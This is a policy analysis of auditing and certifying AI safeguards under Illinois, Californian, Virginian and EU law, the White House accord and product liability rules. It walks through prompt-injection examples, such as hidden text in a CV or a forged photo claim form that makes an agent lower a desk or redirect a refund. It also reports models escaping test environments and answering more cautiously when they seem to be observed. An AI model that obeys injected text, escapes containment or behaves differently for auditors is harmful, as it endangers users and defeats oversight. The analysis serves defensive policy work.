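Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that outside experts will spend up to 200 hours attacking its safeguards before each major release, and that a senior committee will review what they find. The experts break the safeguards after 30 hours. The committee reads their report, judges the risk acceptable and approves the release. An auditor who checks the invoices, logs and minutes would have to report that the company kept its promises. The same auditor would give a worse report to a rival whose safeguards held for all 200 hours but whose committee never met.

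A compliance audit is still worth having, because it can expose a company that skipped its tests or hid the results from its own committee. But the Illinois statute requires an audit of the developer's compliance, which an auditor could complete without sending the model a single message. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) could mislead readers on this point, because its headline describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits "of AI models".

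### What developers have promised about attacks

Much therefore depends on what the developers have promised. They revise their frameworks often, so each promise needs a date.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered models that could seriously help people with basic technical training make, for example, a biological weapon. The safeguards on such a model had to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. Anthropic had to show, partly through red-teaming, that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. It also committed to finding and fixing breaks in the safeguards quickly. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

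OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a looser test. It required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company released a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. The evidence could include expert and automated red-teaming and jailbreak bounty results. An internal advisory group would review the evidence, and the company's leadership would decide.

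Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company would assess how robust its safeguards were, for instance through red-teaming, and a governance body would have to approve the case before general release.

None of these versions set a number of hours, a maximum attack success rate or a grade of attacker. An auditor could test some of the promises much better than others:

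| Promise | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| Red-team the safeguards (all three) | Whether the tests took place, who did them, how long they took and what they found |
| Review the evidence before release (OpenAI, Google) | Whether the reviewers met in time and saw the unfavourable results |
| Repair breaks quickly (Anthropic) | How long the company takes to fix a jailbreak that the auditor reports |
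| Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to succeed consistently (Anthropic) | Repeated success would refute it, but failure would give only a limit for that team and that effort |
| The remaining risk is small enough (OpenAI, Google) | Whether the argument fits the evidence, but not whether the risk really is acceptable |

Companies' promises to fix weaknesses quickly deserve more attention than they usually get. An auditor could anonymously submit a working jailbreak through the channel that outsiders use and time the company's response. She could then try a slightly reworded version to see whether the company had fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording. This test is cheap, has a clear result, and remains useful when attackers change their methods.

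### The Illinois audit

The governor of Illinois signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

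The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report on each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The developer must also not make materially false statements about any of this. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

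*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act's wording is narrower. The duty to report incidents and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so an auditor who kept to the wording could leave them out.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. For third-party assessment, the Act requires only this description and sets no minimum amount of outside testing, although Cooley (2026), another law firm, lists the use of outside evaluators among the law's requirements. The Act also does not require the auditor to carry out attacks. Attack testing becomes compulsory only if the developer promises it, because a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million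 for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that writes "200 hours of expert attack" into its framework breaks the law if it stops at 150, while one that writes "appropriate adversarial testing" can stop whenever it likes. A developer can also weaken a promise, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would then measure later conduct against the weaker version. To prevent this, the state would have to set a minimum, as a banking authority does when it requires a red team to work for at least 12 weeks.

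The report on each new model must list the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces, but not the kinds of input it accepts, so a developer could comply without mentioning that its model reads photographs. The developer would also have no duty to report a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone, even if it worked on every question about nerve agents, because it would not be a "critical safety incident".

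The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as making her read documents on its premises or restricting the notes she takes. These rules are sensible precautions against leaks, but a developer could also use them to slow her down.

The auditor must then report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls and explain the audit method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive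 the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions, so it largely decides what they can read.

An attack test would not be a great burden on companies of this size. At the consultancy rate of $200 an hour used earlier, a 400-hour test would cost $80,000, or 0.016% of the smallest revenue that brings a company under the law. Accountants can't do this work, but the Act already lets an audit firm hire people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The published report could give the hours spent, the attackers' access and the number of breaks, but leave out the working jailbreaks.

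### California and Virginia

California's main law for frontier developers, SB 53, inspired much of the Illinois Act and requires developers to publish similar frameworks and reports. As Cooley explains, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit of compliance.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026) defend California's approach as a way to learn. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting too long leaves the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to verify it. This is a reasonable first step when the companies hold most of the expertise. But verification is still weak, and the report itself says that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

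Two newer Californian laws and one in Virginia concern the auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of such auditors and recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027. The coalition's optimism about these measures is to be expected, since it campaigns for them and gave evidence on the Californian bills.

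| Law | Who must undergo an audit | Against what | Auditor's access | What becomes public | Attack testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | One section of the Act, including the developer's own framework | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules | A summary and a redacted report | Not required |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | No audit | No audit | The developer's framework and model reports | Not required |
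| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Standards to come | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | A study of licensing | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The working groups in California have the best opportunity to change the last column. If they only set qualifications for auditors, a registered auditor will still be able to approve a developer that has never given a competent attacker access to its model. They could also require every audit report to state who attacked the system, with what access and for how long, or to state that nobody did.

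### The White House accord

The federal arrangement is a two-page document that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator to check them too, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

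The controls concern risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other people's systems. This became urgent after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had got out of test environments. A model attacking other systems is a different problem from an attacker manipulating a model, although an attacker can use prompt injection to make a model attack others. The accord's description of the controls is clearer about models that attack other systems.

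On 3 December the companies and the administration added dates, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

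Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, so an auditor who started at once would have little more than a plan to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every December deadline by signing a contract.

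The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding, and according to Mascellino it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke a public promise to the president might still lose government business or get bad publicity, but only if somebody found out, and the accord as described doesn't require the auditor to publish anything.

In the December statement, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas the accord refers to assessing whether controls work. The newer wording is useful because an auditor who took it seriously would have grounds to ask for access to the models and time to attack them.

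In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) identifies a different gap in the accord, which doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An audit firm might help design the controls and then give a favourable opinion on them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules about who can provide it, but her account of the gap is right.

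### Who chooses and pays

A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, provides unusually direct evidence on why the choice of auditor matters. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who needed the regulator's approval. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the trial, which changed these terms for about half of 473 plants over two years.

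The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the reformed group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, other engineers repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

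Under the old system, auditors routinely filed false reports. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks put the figure at 59%. If every plant they reported as over the limit really was, more than half of their reports of compliance were false. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, so the plants appeared to comply.

The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants in the reformed group then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to report falsely low readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Their skill and character were the same in both, so the difference came from the terms of the job.

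The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety, because an engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare a number with a limit, while a back-checker who fails to reproduce a jailbreak may have been unlucky. But vaguer criteria probably give an auditor who depends on the client more room to please it, which makes the Gujarat result more worrying for AI.

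Illinois prohibits developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and developers from making payment depend on the result. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year, which gives the auditor a financial reason to report favorably. The White House accord also lets the company choose. Registration in California and licensing in Virginia would keep out some incompetent firms, but official approval did not stop Gujarat's auditors from misreporting.

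Transparency Coalition argues that auditors put their reputations at stake, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example also counts against relying on reputation to keep auditors careful, since the threat of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving the books. The discussion of auditors' liability considers whether the prospect of lawsuits would make AI auditors more careful.

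Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat design without building a new system. It will already be charging large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering the Act. The state could collect audit fees the same way, pay the auditors itself and assign them from an approved list. A developer should be able to reject an auditor who works for a competitor, but not to keep rejecting auditors until it gets the one it wants.

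Back-checks would also transfer to AI audits. Suppose an audit covers 20 claims, and a second team re-examines four of them at random. If the first auditor falsely approved one claim, the second team has a 20% chance of checking it. If she falsely approved three, it has a 51% chance of checking at least one. As with the random inspections described earlier, an auditor's risk of having a false approval re-examined would accumulate over repeated audits.

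### Access and levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can examine too little. In their proposal for frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their work supports, and define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

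These levels describe how certain an auditor can be that a developer's claim is true, not how secure the model is. At the highest level, the auditor could be almost certain of a claim that an expert needs seven hours to break the model's safeguards. The Common Criteria levels grade the attacker that a product should resist. A buyer would need both ratings, because it is easy to misjudge security when a strong claim has little evidence or a weak claim has excellent evidence.

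The kind of access auditors need is also disputed. In Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. The Illinois Act grants access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews, so a developer could argue that its engineers don't have to answer questions.

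Developers have offered more than the laws demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. They may have done so because they take audits seriously, or because they expect the bill's audits to be easy to pass.

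Chiodo calls Amodei's plan extremely naive, because auditors with a badge and a desk would make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects political and commercial interests to determine what the company redacts. The danger is real, but Chiodo's two demands conflict, because an auditor who needs access to people will get to know them. Rotating auditors regularly and having a third party pay them would reduce the problem without denying auditors access.

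Redaction is harder to fix. A developer has good reasons to hide a working jailbreak but bad ones for hiding how quickly somebody found it, and outsiders can't tell which of the two a redaction covers. An official with security clearance could compare the full report with the published one and decide whether each redaction was justified. Amodei's promise not to redact bad news would be more credible if somebody outside Anthropic could check that he had kept it.

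A model may also behave differently for an auditor than for other users. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats a fraudster should therefore conceal her identity from it.

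Chiodo would go further and sample the model's behaviour when nothing suggests to it that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of ordinary use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. He is right about attacks nobody has tried yet, since the sample wouldn't contain them, but the sample could show whether the model behaves worse with customers than with auditors. An audit of safeguards therefore needs both sampling and a method for anticipating new problems.

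Both also need experts, who are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because otherwise some of the work goes unreviewed. The same few experts often move between companies, government and research. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the report wrong, but an audit regime will need rules for them, such as a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited.

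Some commercial auditors already combine the two kinds of work. Desai describes a joint offering from an American accountants' association and an AI certification company that pairs an ordinary examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The retailer might get more from that than from an audit of its model's developer, provided the testers use the photograph button.

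## Keeping a certificate valid as systems and attacks change

Quarterly testing leaves up to three months between tests of an AI agent, and most certificates leave far longer. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can issue a certificate for up to five years. In that time, the certificate can go out of date because the developer changes the system by replacing the model, rewriting its instructions or connecting a new tool. It can also go out of date if the system stays the same but somebody invents a better attack.

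A law can require a new assessment before a developer changes its system, because the developer knows when the change is coming. Attackers don't announce new attacks, so the rules for those depend on monitoring, reports and repairs.

### Seven models in one year

Anthropic released seven models in 2025. Suppose an auditor had attacked the company's models once a year, on 31 December:

| Release date in 2025 | Model | Days from release to audit |
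|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 310 |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 223 |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 148 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 |
| 15 October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 |

If the auditor had tested only the newest model, six of the seven would have gone unaudited. If she had tested all seven, attackers would still have had access to each for an average of 159 days before she started. A different date wouldn't have helped much. For example, an audit on 1 March would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet within a week of its release, but the other six would have gone untested until the following March.

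The table also leaves out changes to filters, instructions and tools between releases. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, writes that developers often send randomly chosen users to a version still in testing, so on the day of the audit some customers may be using a model the auditor never sees.

An Illinois audit of the developer's conduct could still check the records for all seven models afterwards. To test the models in time, the auditor would have to schedule tests around release dates instead of at fixed intervals. At the earlier estimate of $80,000 for a 400-hour attack, seven tests would cost $560,000, which a company of this size can easily afford. The company would probably object more to the delay, since five testers need two weeks to work 400 hours.

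### When a changed system counts as a new one

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". As Schnurr sets out, this is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. This example is a poor guide to language models, because adding one sentence to the instructions can matter more than changing the operating system.

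Suppose an employer buys the hiring program and uses it to choose staff for promotion. It adds attendance records, performance reviews and a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. Schnurr considers a very similar set of changes likely to be a substantial modification. The employer would then become the provider and have to assess the system itself. The software company would have to help, and under Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, that help now expressly includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes.

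Smaller changes are harder to classify. The employer might retrain the program on the past year's applications, or use the settings page to lower the score needed for an interview. The software company might switch to a newer version of the rented model. If the program had always used the latest Claude Sonnet, the underlying model would have changed twice between February and October 2025.

Much depends in these cases on what the first assessment foresaw, which gives a provider a reason to describe future changes broadly. A statement such as "We may replace the model with a newer version" would cover almost anything. A notified body or authority should therefore also expect conditions, such as requiring each new model to pass the same fixed test suite and withstand 40 hours of attacks by the same red team. Schnurr notes that planned changes in systems that keep learning must stay within the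 limits of the original risk assessment, and the same principle would suit planned replacements.

Changing one system can also make another perform worse, even if the other stays the same. In Schnurr's hospital example, one program rates the risk of an operation, and two others use the rating to advise on anaesthetics and to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its program under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two programs now receive ratings unlike those in their tests, and may perform worse. An attacker could exploit the same kind of connection. If the software company lets the hiring program send emails, hidden text in a CV that could previously only change a ranking might now make the program send a message in the employer's name.

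In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight. Safeguards belong on that list because a developer can make a system much easier to attack by loosening a filter, without altering the model.

### Monitoring a system in use

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use, such as remote biometric identification, and five for AI in a regulated product. The provider can extend it after a re-assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline.

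None of this applies to the hiring program, because the software company assesses it without a notified body. There is no certificate to expire or be withdrawn, and the company only has to keep its own declaration of conformity up to date.

That leaves post-market monitoring. The provider must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Employers must monitor the system too, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

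The amended Act replaces a binding template for monitoring plans with guidance. The Commission must adopt this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply. A plan that tracks only complaints and average accuracy would miss most cheating, because applicants who cheat successfully don't complain. A useful plan for the hiring program would compare the text a recruiter can see in each CV with the text the model receives.

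The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, it gives providers up to 15 days to report, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread breach or a disruption of critical infrastructure. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes a draft reporting template that the Commission published that September.

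An attack that works but has not yet caused one of these harms is not a serious incident. If a researcher showed the software company a line of white text that puts any applicant first, this rule would not require the company to report it.

### When somebody finds a weakness in a certified product

Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, certificates normally last no more than five years, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex. The regulation also requires holders to watch for reports of weaknesses and publish a way for outsiders to submit them. A holder who learns of a possible weakness must analyse its effect and, where applicable, score the attack on the points scale.

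The next step depends on the score. If only an attacker stronger than the certified class could exploit the weakness, the certificate remains valid and the holder keeps monitoring. If an attacker in that class or a weaker one could exploit it and the holder can repair the product, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no repair is possible, the body must withdraw the certificate.

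The body can suspend the certificate in the meantime, initially for up to 42 days, and for up to a year with the national authority's permission. The holder must tell purchasers and the public, and stop advertising the product as certified. But under the regulation, a suspension does not affect the certificate's validity, so a buyer who asks only whether a certificate is "valid" could get a misleading answer.

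An unchanged product can also go back to the laboratory because attacks have improved. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified the possible outcomes. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The original laboratory does the work and reuses whatever results still apply. This saves time, but evaluators can miss the same flaw repeatedly, as they did with the Infineon chips.

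National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates each year. If they checked only that minimum and chose at random, a certificate would have an 18% chance of being checked at least once in five years. They choose partly by risk, so the chance should be higher for the products that matter most.

### Repairing a product without losing its certificate

A certificate holder promises that every product it sells as certified is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested, which a repaired product is not. The 2025 regulation classifies changes as minor if they do not weaken the assurance in the certificate and major if they might. Major changes, such as fixing an exploitable vulnerability, require a new evaluation. A developer that fixes a vulnerability immediately may therefore be selling an uncertified product. It can keep its certificate by waiting for the laboratory,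 but the product remains vulnerable in the meantime.

There are good reasons to test repairs, since a hurried fix can break something else. The scheme's solution is to let the laboratory assess the developer's patching procedure in advance, as part of the original certification. Afterwards the developer can act at different speeds:

| What the patch does | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the certified part | Apply it and report it within five working days |
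| Makes a minor change planned in advance | Apply it and send it to the laboratory within five working days |
| Fixes a confirmed weakness with critical effects | Release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product |
| Makes a major change to fix a less serious weakness | Go through an ordinary review of the certificate |

The third row resolves the conflict in the most dangerous case by allowing an untested fix for a short time rather than leaving a known hole open. The fourth row is less satisfactory because a weakness that looks moderate can become critical once somebody publishes software that exploits it, and by then the developer may have spent weeks in the slower procedure. A developer that left patching out of its original application can't use the quick routes at all.

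The AI Act has no comparable emergency route. Its definition refers to changes that "affect" compliance and doesn't distinguish improvements from setbacks, so even a change that only improves security could arguably require a new assessment. Similarly, a company that sold its system before December 2027 could lose the exemption for older systems if it redesigned the system to resist attacks.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in nearly the same way, but the Commission has explained how to apply the definition to updates. Under its draft guidance, as Schnurr describes it, the classification depends on whether an update brings risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for instance by enabling a new kind of attack. The final version of July 2026 makes routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate work, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's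 *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. The coalition had lobbied for such changes, but the approach is sensible and the AI guidelines should adopt it.

They would need an extra condition for models. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually tell which functions it affects, but a developer that retrains a model to ignore hidden instructions can't be sure what else has changed, as Grok 4.5's uneven results suggest.

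A company can often avoid choosing between releasing an untested repair and leaving a vulnerability open by closing the affected channel first. The retailer could switch off the photograph button within minutes of learning about the forged claim form, and no laboratory would need to confirm that the agent no longer reads photographs. It could then try a filter or a retrained model on a copy of the agent, run the fixed test suite, and bring in the red team before turning the button back on. Meanwhile, the certificate should list the channel as closed. If closing the channel would shut down the whole service, the developer should release the repair at once and let the certificate lapse if nobody has retested the system by a set date, perhaps 30 days later.

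### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available.

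TechTarget says the reporting duty covers a vulnerability only if somebody has used it in a real attack, which excludes flaws that the manufacturer patches first. A jailbreak from a bounty programme would therefore not qualify. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, and a customer complaint or a news story can be enough to start the reporting period.

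The law covers products with digital elements and the remote services that support them. It would cover a hiring program that employers install on their own computers, but might not cover a chatbot available only through a website. If an applicant used hidden text to manipulate the installed program, the company would arguably have to send a warning the next day, even though the attack might never count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

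The remaining product rules apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The first supporting standard, published on 18 November 2026, sets general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its life. The European Commission says more than 30 standards are in preparation and that detailed requirements for particular types of product will follow. The first standard can help a company organise its repairs, but it is too general for a laboratory to use in deciding whether a repaired AI agent is secure enough.

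### What continuing measures add

A bug bounty brings in attackers whom the laboratory didn't hire, and they may use methods that didn't exist when the laboratory ran its tests. It is most useful when its terms are broader than the certificate's scope. If the retailer rewarded only attacks by typed message, the bounty would leave out the same kinds of attack that the laboratory did.

The retailer learns more from repeated red-teaming than from an unclaimed bounty, because it knows who tried and for how long. If it paid for 480 hours a year in one annual test, the team would have a 99% chance of finding a flaw that takes it 100 hours to find on average. Twelve monthly tests of 40 hours would have the same chance if the agent stayed unchanged and the team kept its notes. Monthly tests would also cover a newly published attack after about two weeks on average, instead of six months. But if the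 retailer replaced the model every two months, each version would get only 80 hours of testing, and the chance of finding such a flaw in a given version would fall to 55%.

Monitoring covers whatever attackers do through any open channel, including those missing from the certificate, but somebody has to recognise a failure. The retailer could detect the forged claim form on its first use by comparing the account that receives each refund with the card that paid for the furniture. No such check exists for a hiring program, because nobody knows for certain which applicant should have come first.

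Incident reports let companies learn from attacks on others. The Common Criteria scheme requires a certificate holder to warn the holders of certificates that depend on its product, so a chip maker must alert the company that builds its chip into a passport. Model developers should have the same duty towards companies that build on their models, since an attack on one shop's agent may work on hundreds of others. The AI Act requires written agreements between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems, which could include this duty. The retailer's agent isn't high-risk, so the retailer would have to negotiate for those warnings itself.

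## Liability of developers and deployers

If no warning reaches the retailer in time and an attack harms a customer, she can seek compensation. The attacker will usually be hard to find, so she will probably claim against the retailer that deployed the agent or the company that developed the model.

The customer hardly needs liability law to recover the stolen refund. The retailer owed her money and paid it to a stranger, so under ordinary contract law it normally still owes her the money, regardless of what the laboratory tested. Compensation is harder to get when an attack injures her or destroys her property.

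Suppose that in January 2027 the retailer puts into service a new version of the agent that can also connect to the motorised desks the retailer sells and move them up and down to diagnose faults. The laboratory again tests only typed messages. A vandal then posts a new damage claim form with a pale grey note telling the agent to lower the desk. A customer attaches the form to her complaint, and the desk comes down, breaking two of her fingers and her laptop.

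### Who pays in the EU, and for which losses

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets the EU's new rules for such claims. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the uncorrected date of 9 December. The customer has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

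Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the Directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The retailer is also a manufacturer, because it developed the agent for its own use. The model is a component, and its developer is liable too if a defect in the model made the agent defective. If both are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and no contract between the retailer and the model's developer can reduce what she receives.

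A retailer that buys a finished agent can become liable as a manufacturer by changing it. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, this happens when the retailer changes the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and the change creates or increases a danger. Connecting a complaints agent to motorised desks could well qualify, and adding a photograph button to an agent designed for typed messages might.

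The Directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Effect of the attack | Is the loss covered? |
|---|---|
| The desk injures the customer and breaks a laptop she uses at home and for work | Yes, because the exclusion applies only to property used exclusively for professional purposes |
| The agent deletes room plans and photographs from a customer's private account | Yes |
| The agent deletes an interior designer's client files | No, because these are professional data |
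| The agent pays a refund to a fraudster | No, because the customer has lost only money |
| Hidden text in a rival's CV costs a job applicant a post | No, unless it also causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

If the customer has a covered injury, she can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost while her fingers heal. But many attacks on AI systems cause only financial loss. A thief who uses a forged face to empty a bank account causes no loss that the Directive covers, so the Directive gives the bank no reason to test for injection attacks. The victim may still have a claim under contract or national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

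### Whether the agent was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several that the Directive lists favour the customer. The retailer gave her a button for attaching photographs, so attaching one was a reasonably foreseeable use. The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of connected products such as the desk. A customer who sends a picture of a scratched desk is entitled to expect that the desk won't start moving.

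Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements are another listed circumstance. If the customer shows that the agent broke a mandatory requirement meant to protect against this kind of injury, the court presumes that the agent was defective. She may have no such requirement to rely on in January 2027, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and most of the Cyber Resilience Act will not apply yet.

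The Directive has no opposite presumption that a product is safe because it meets the requirements. The AI Act's presumption of conformity helps a company in a dispute with the authorities, but in an injury claim, conformity is only one circumstance among many. A manufacturer does have a defence if the defect is "due to compliance" with legal requirements. This defence would not help the retailer, because no law required it to build an agent that let photographs control a desk.

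### How the customer proves her claim

The customer can't see the agent's instructions or logs. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the retailer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She should ask for the certificate, the laboratory's test plan and the record of what the agent received and did. The retailer can ask the court to keep trade secrets confidential. But if the retailer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the agent was defective.

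The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A complaints agent that obeys strangers is plainly malfunctioning, so a judge is unlikely to be persuaded if the retailer argues that the agent only followed the instructions in the image.

Less obvious failures are harder to prove. Suppose the agent had lowered the desk during an ordinary typed conversation, and experts disagreed about why. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the customer would only have to show that a defect was likely, and the same rule can help with causation. The retailer can rebut any of these presumptions, and its main evidence would be its test records. Two thousand clean tests with typed messages would help if the attack had come as a typed message, but not if it had come as a photograph.

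### The vandal, and attacks nobody knew about

Under the Directive, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. The retailer would therefore have to pay the customer in full and then try to recover the money from the vandal.

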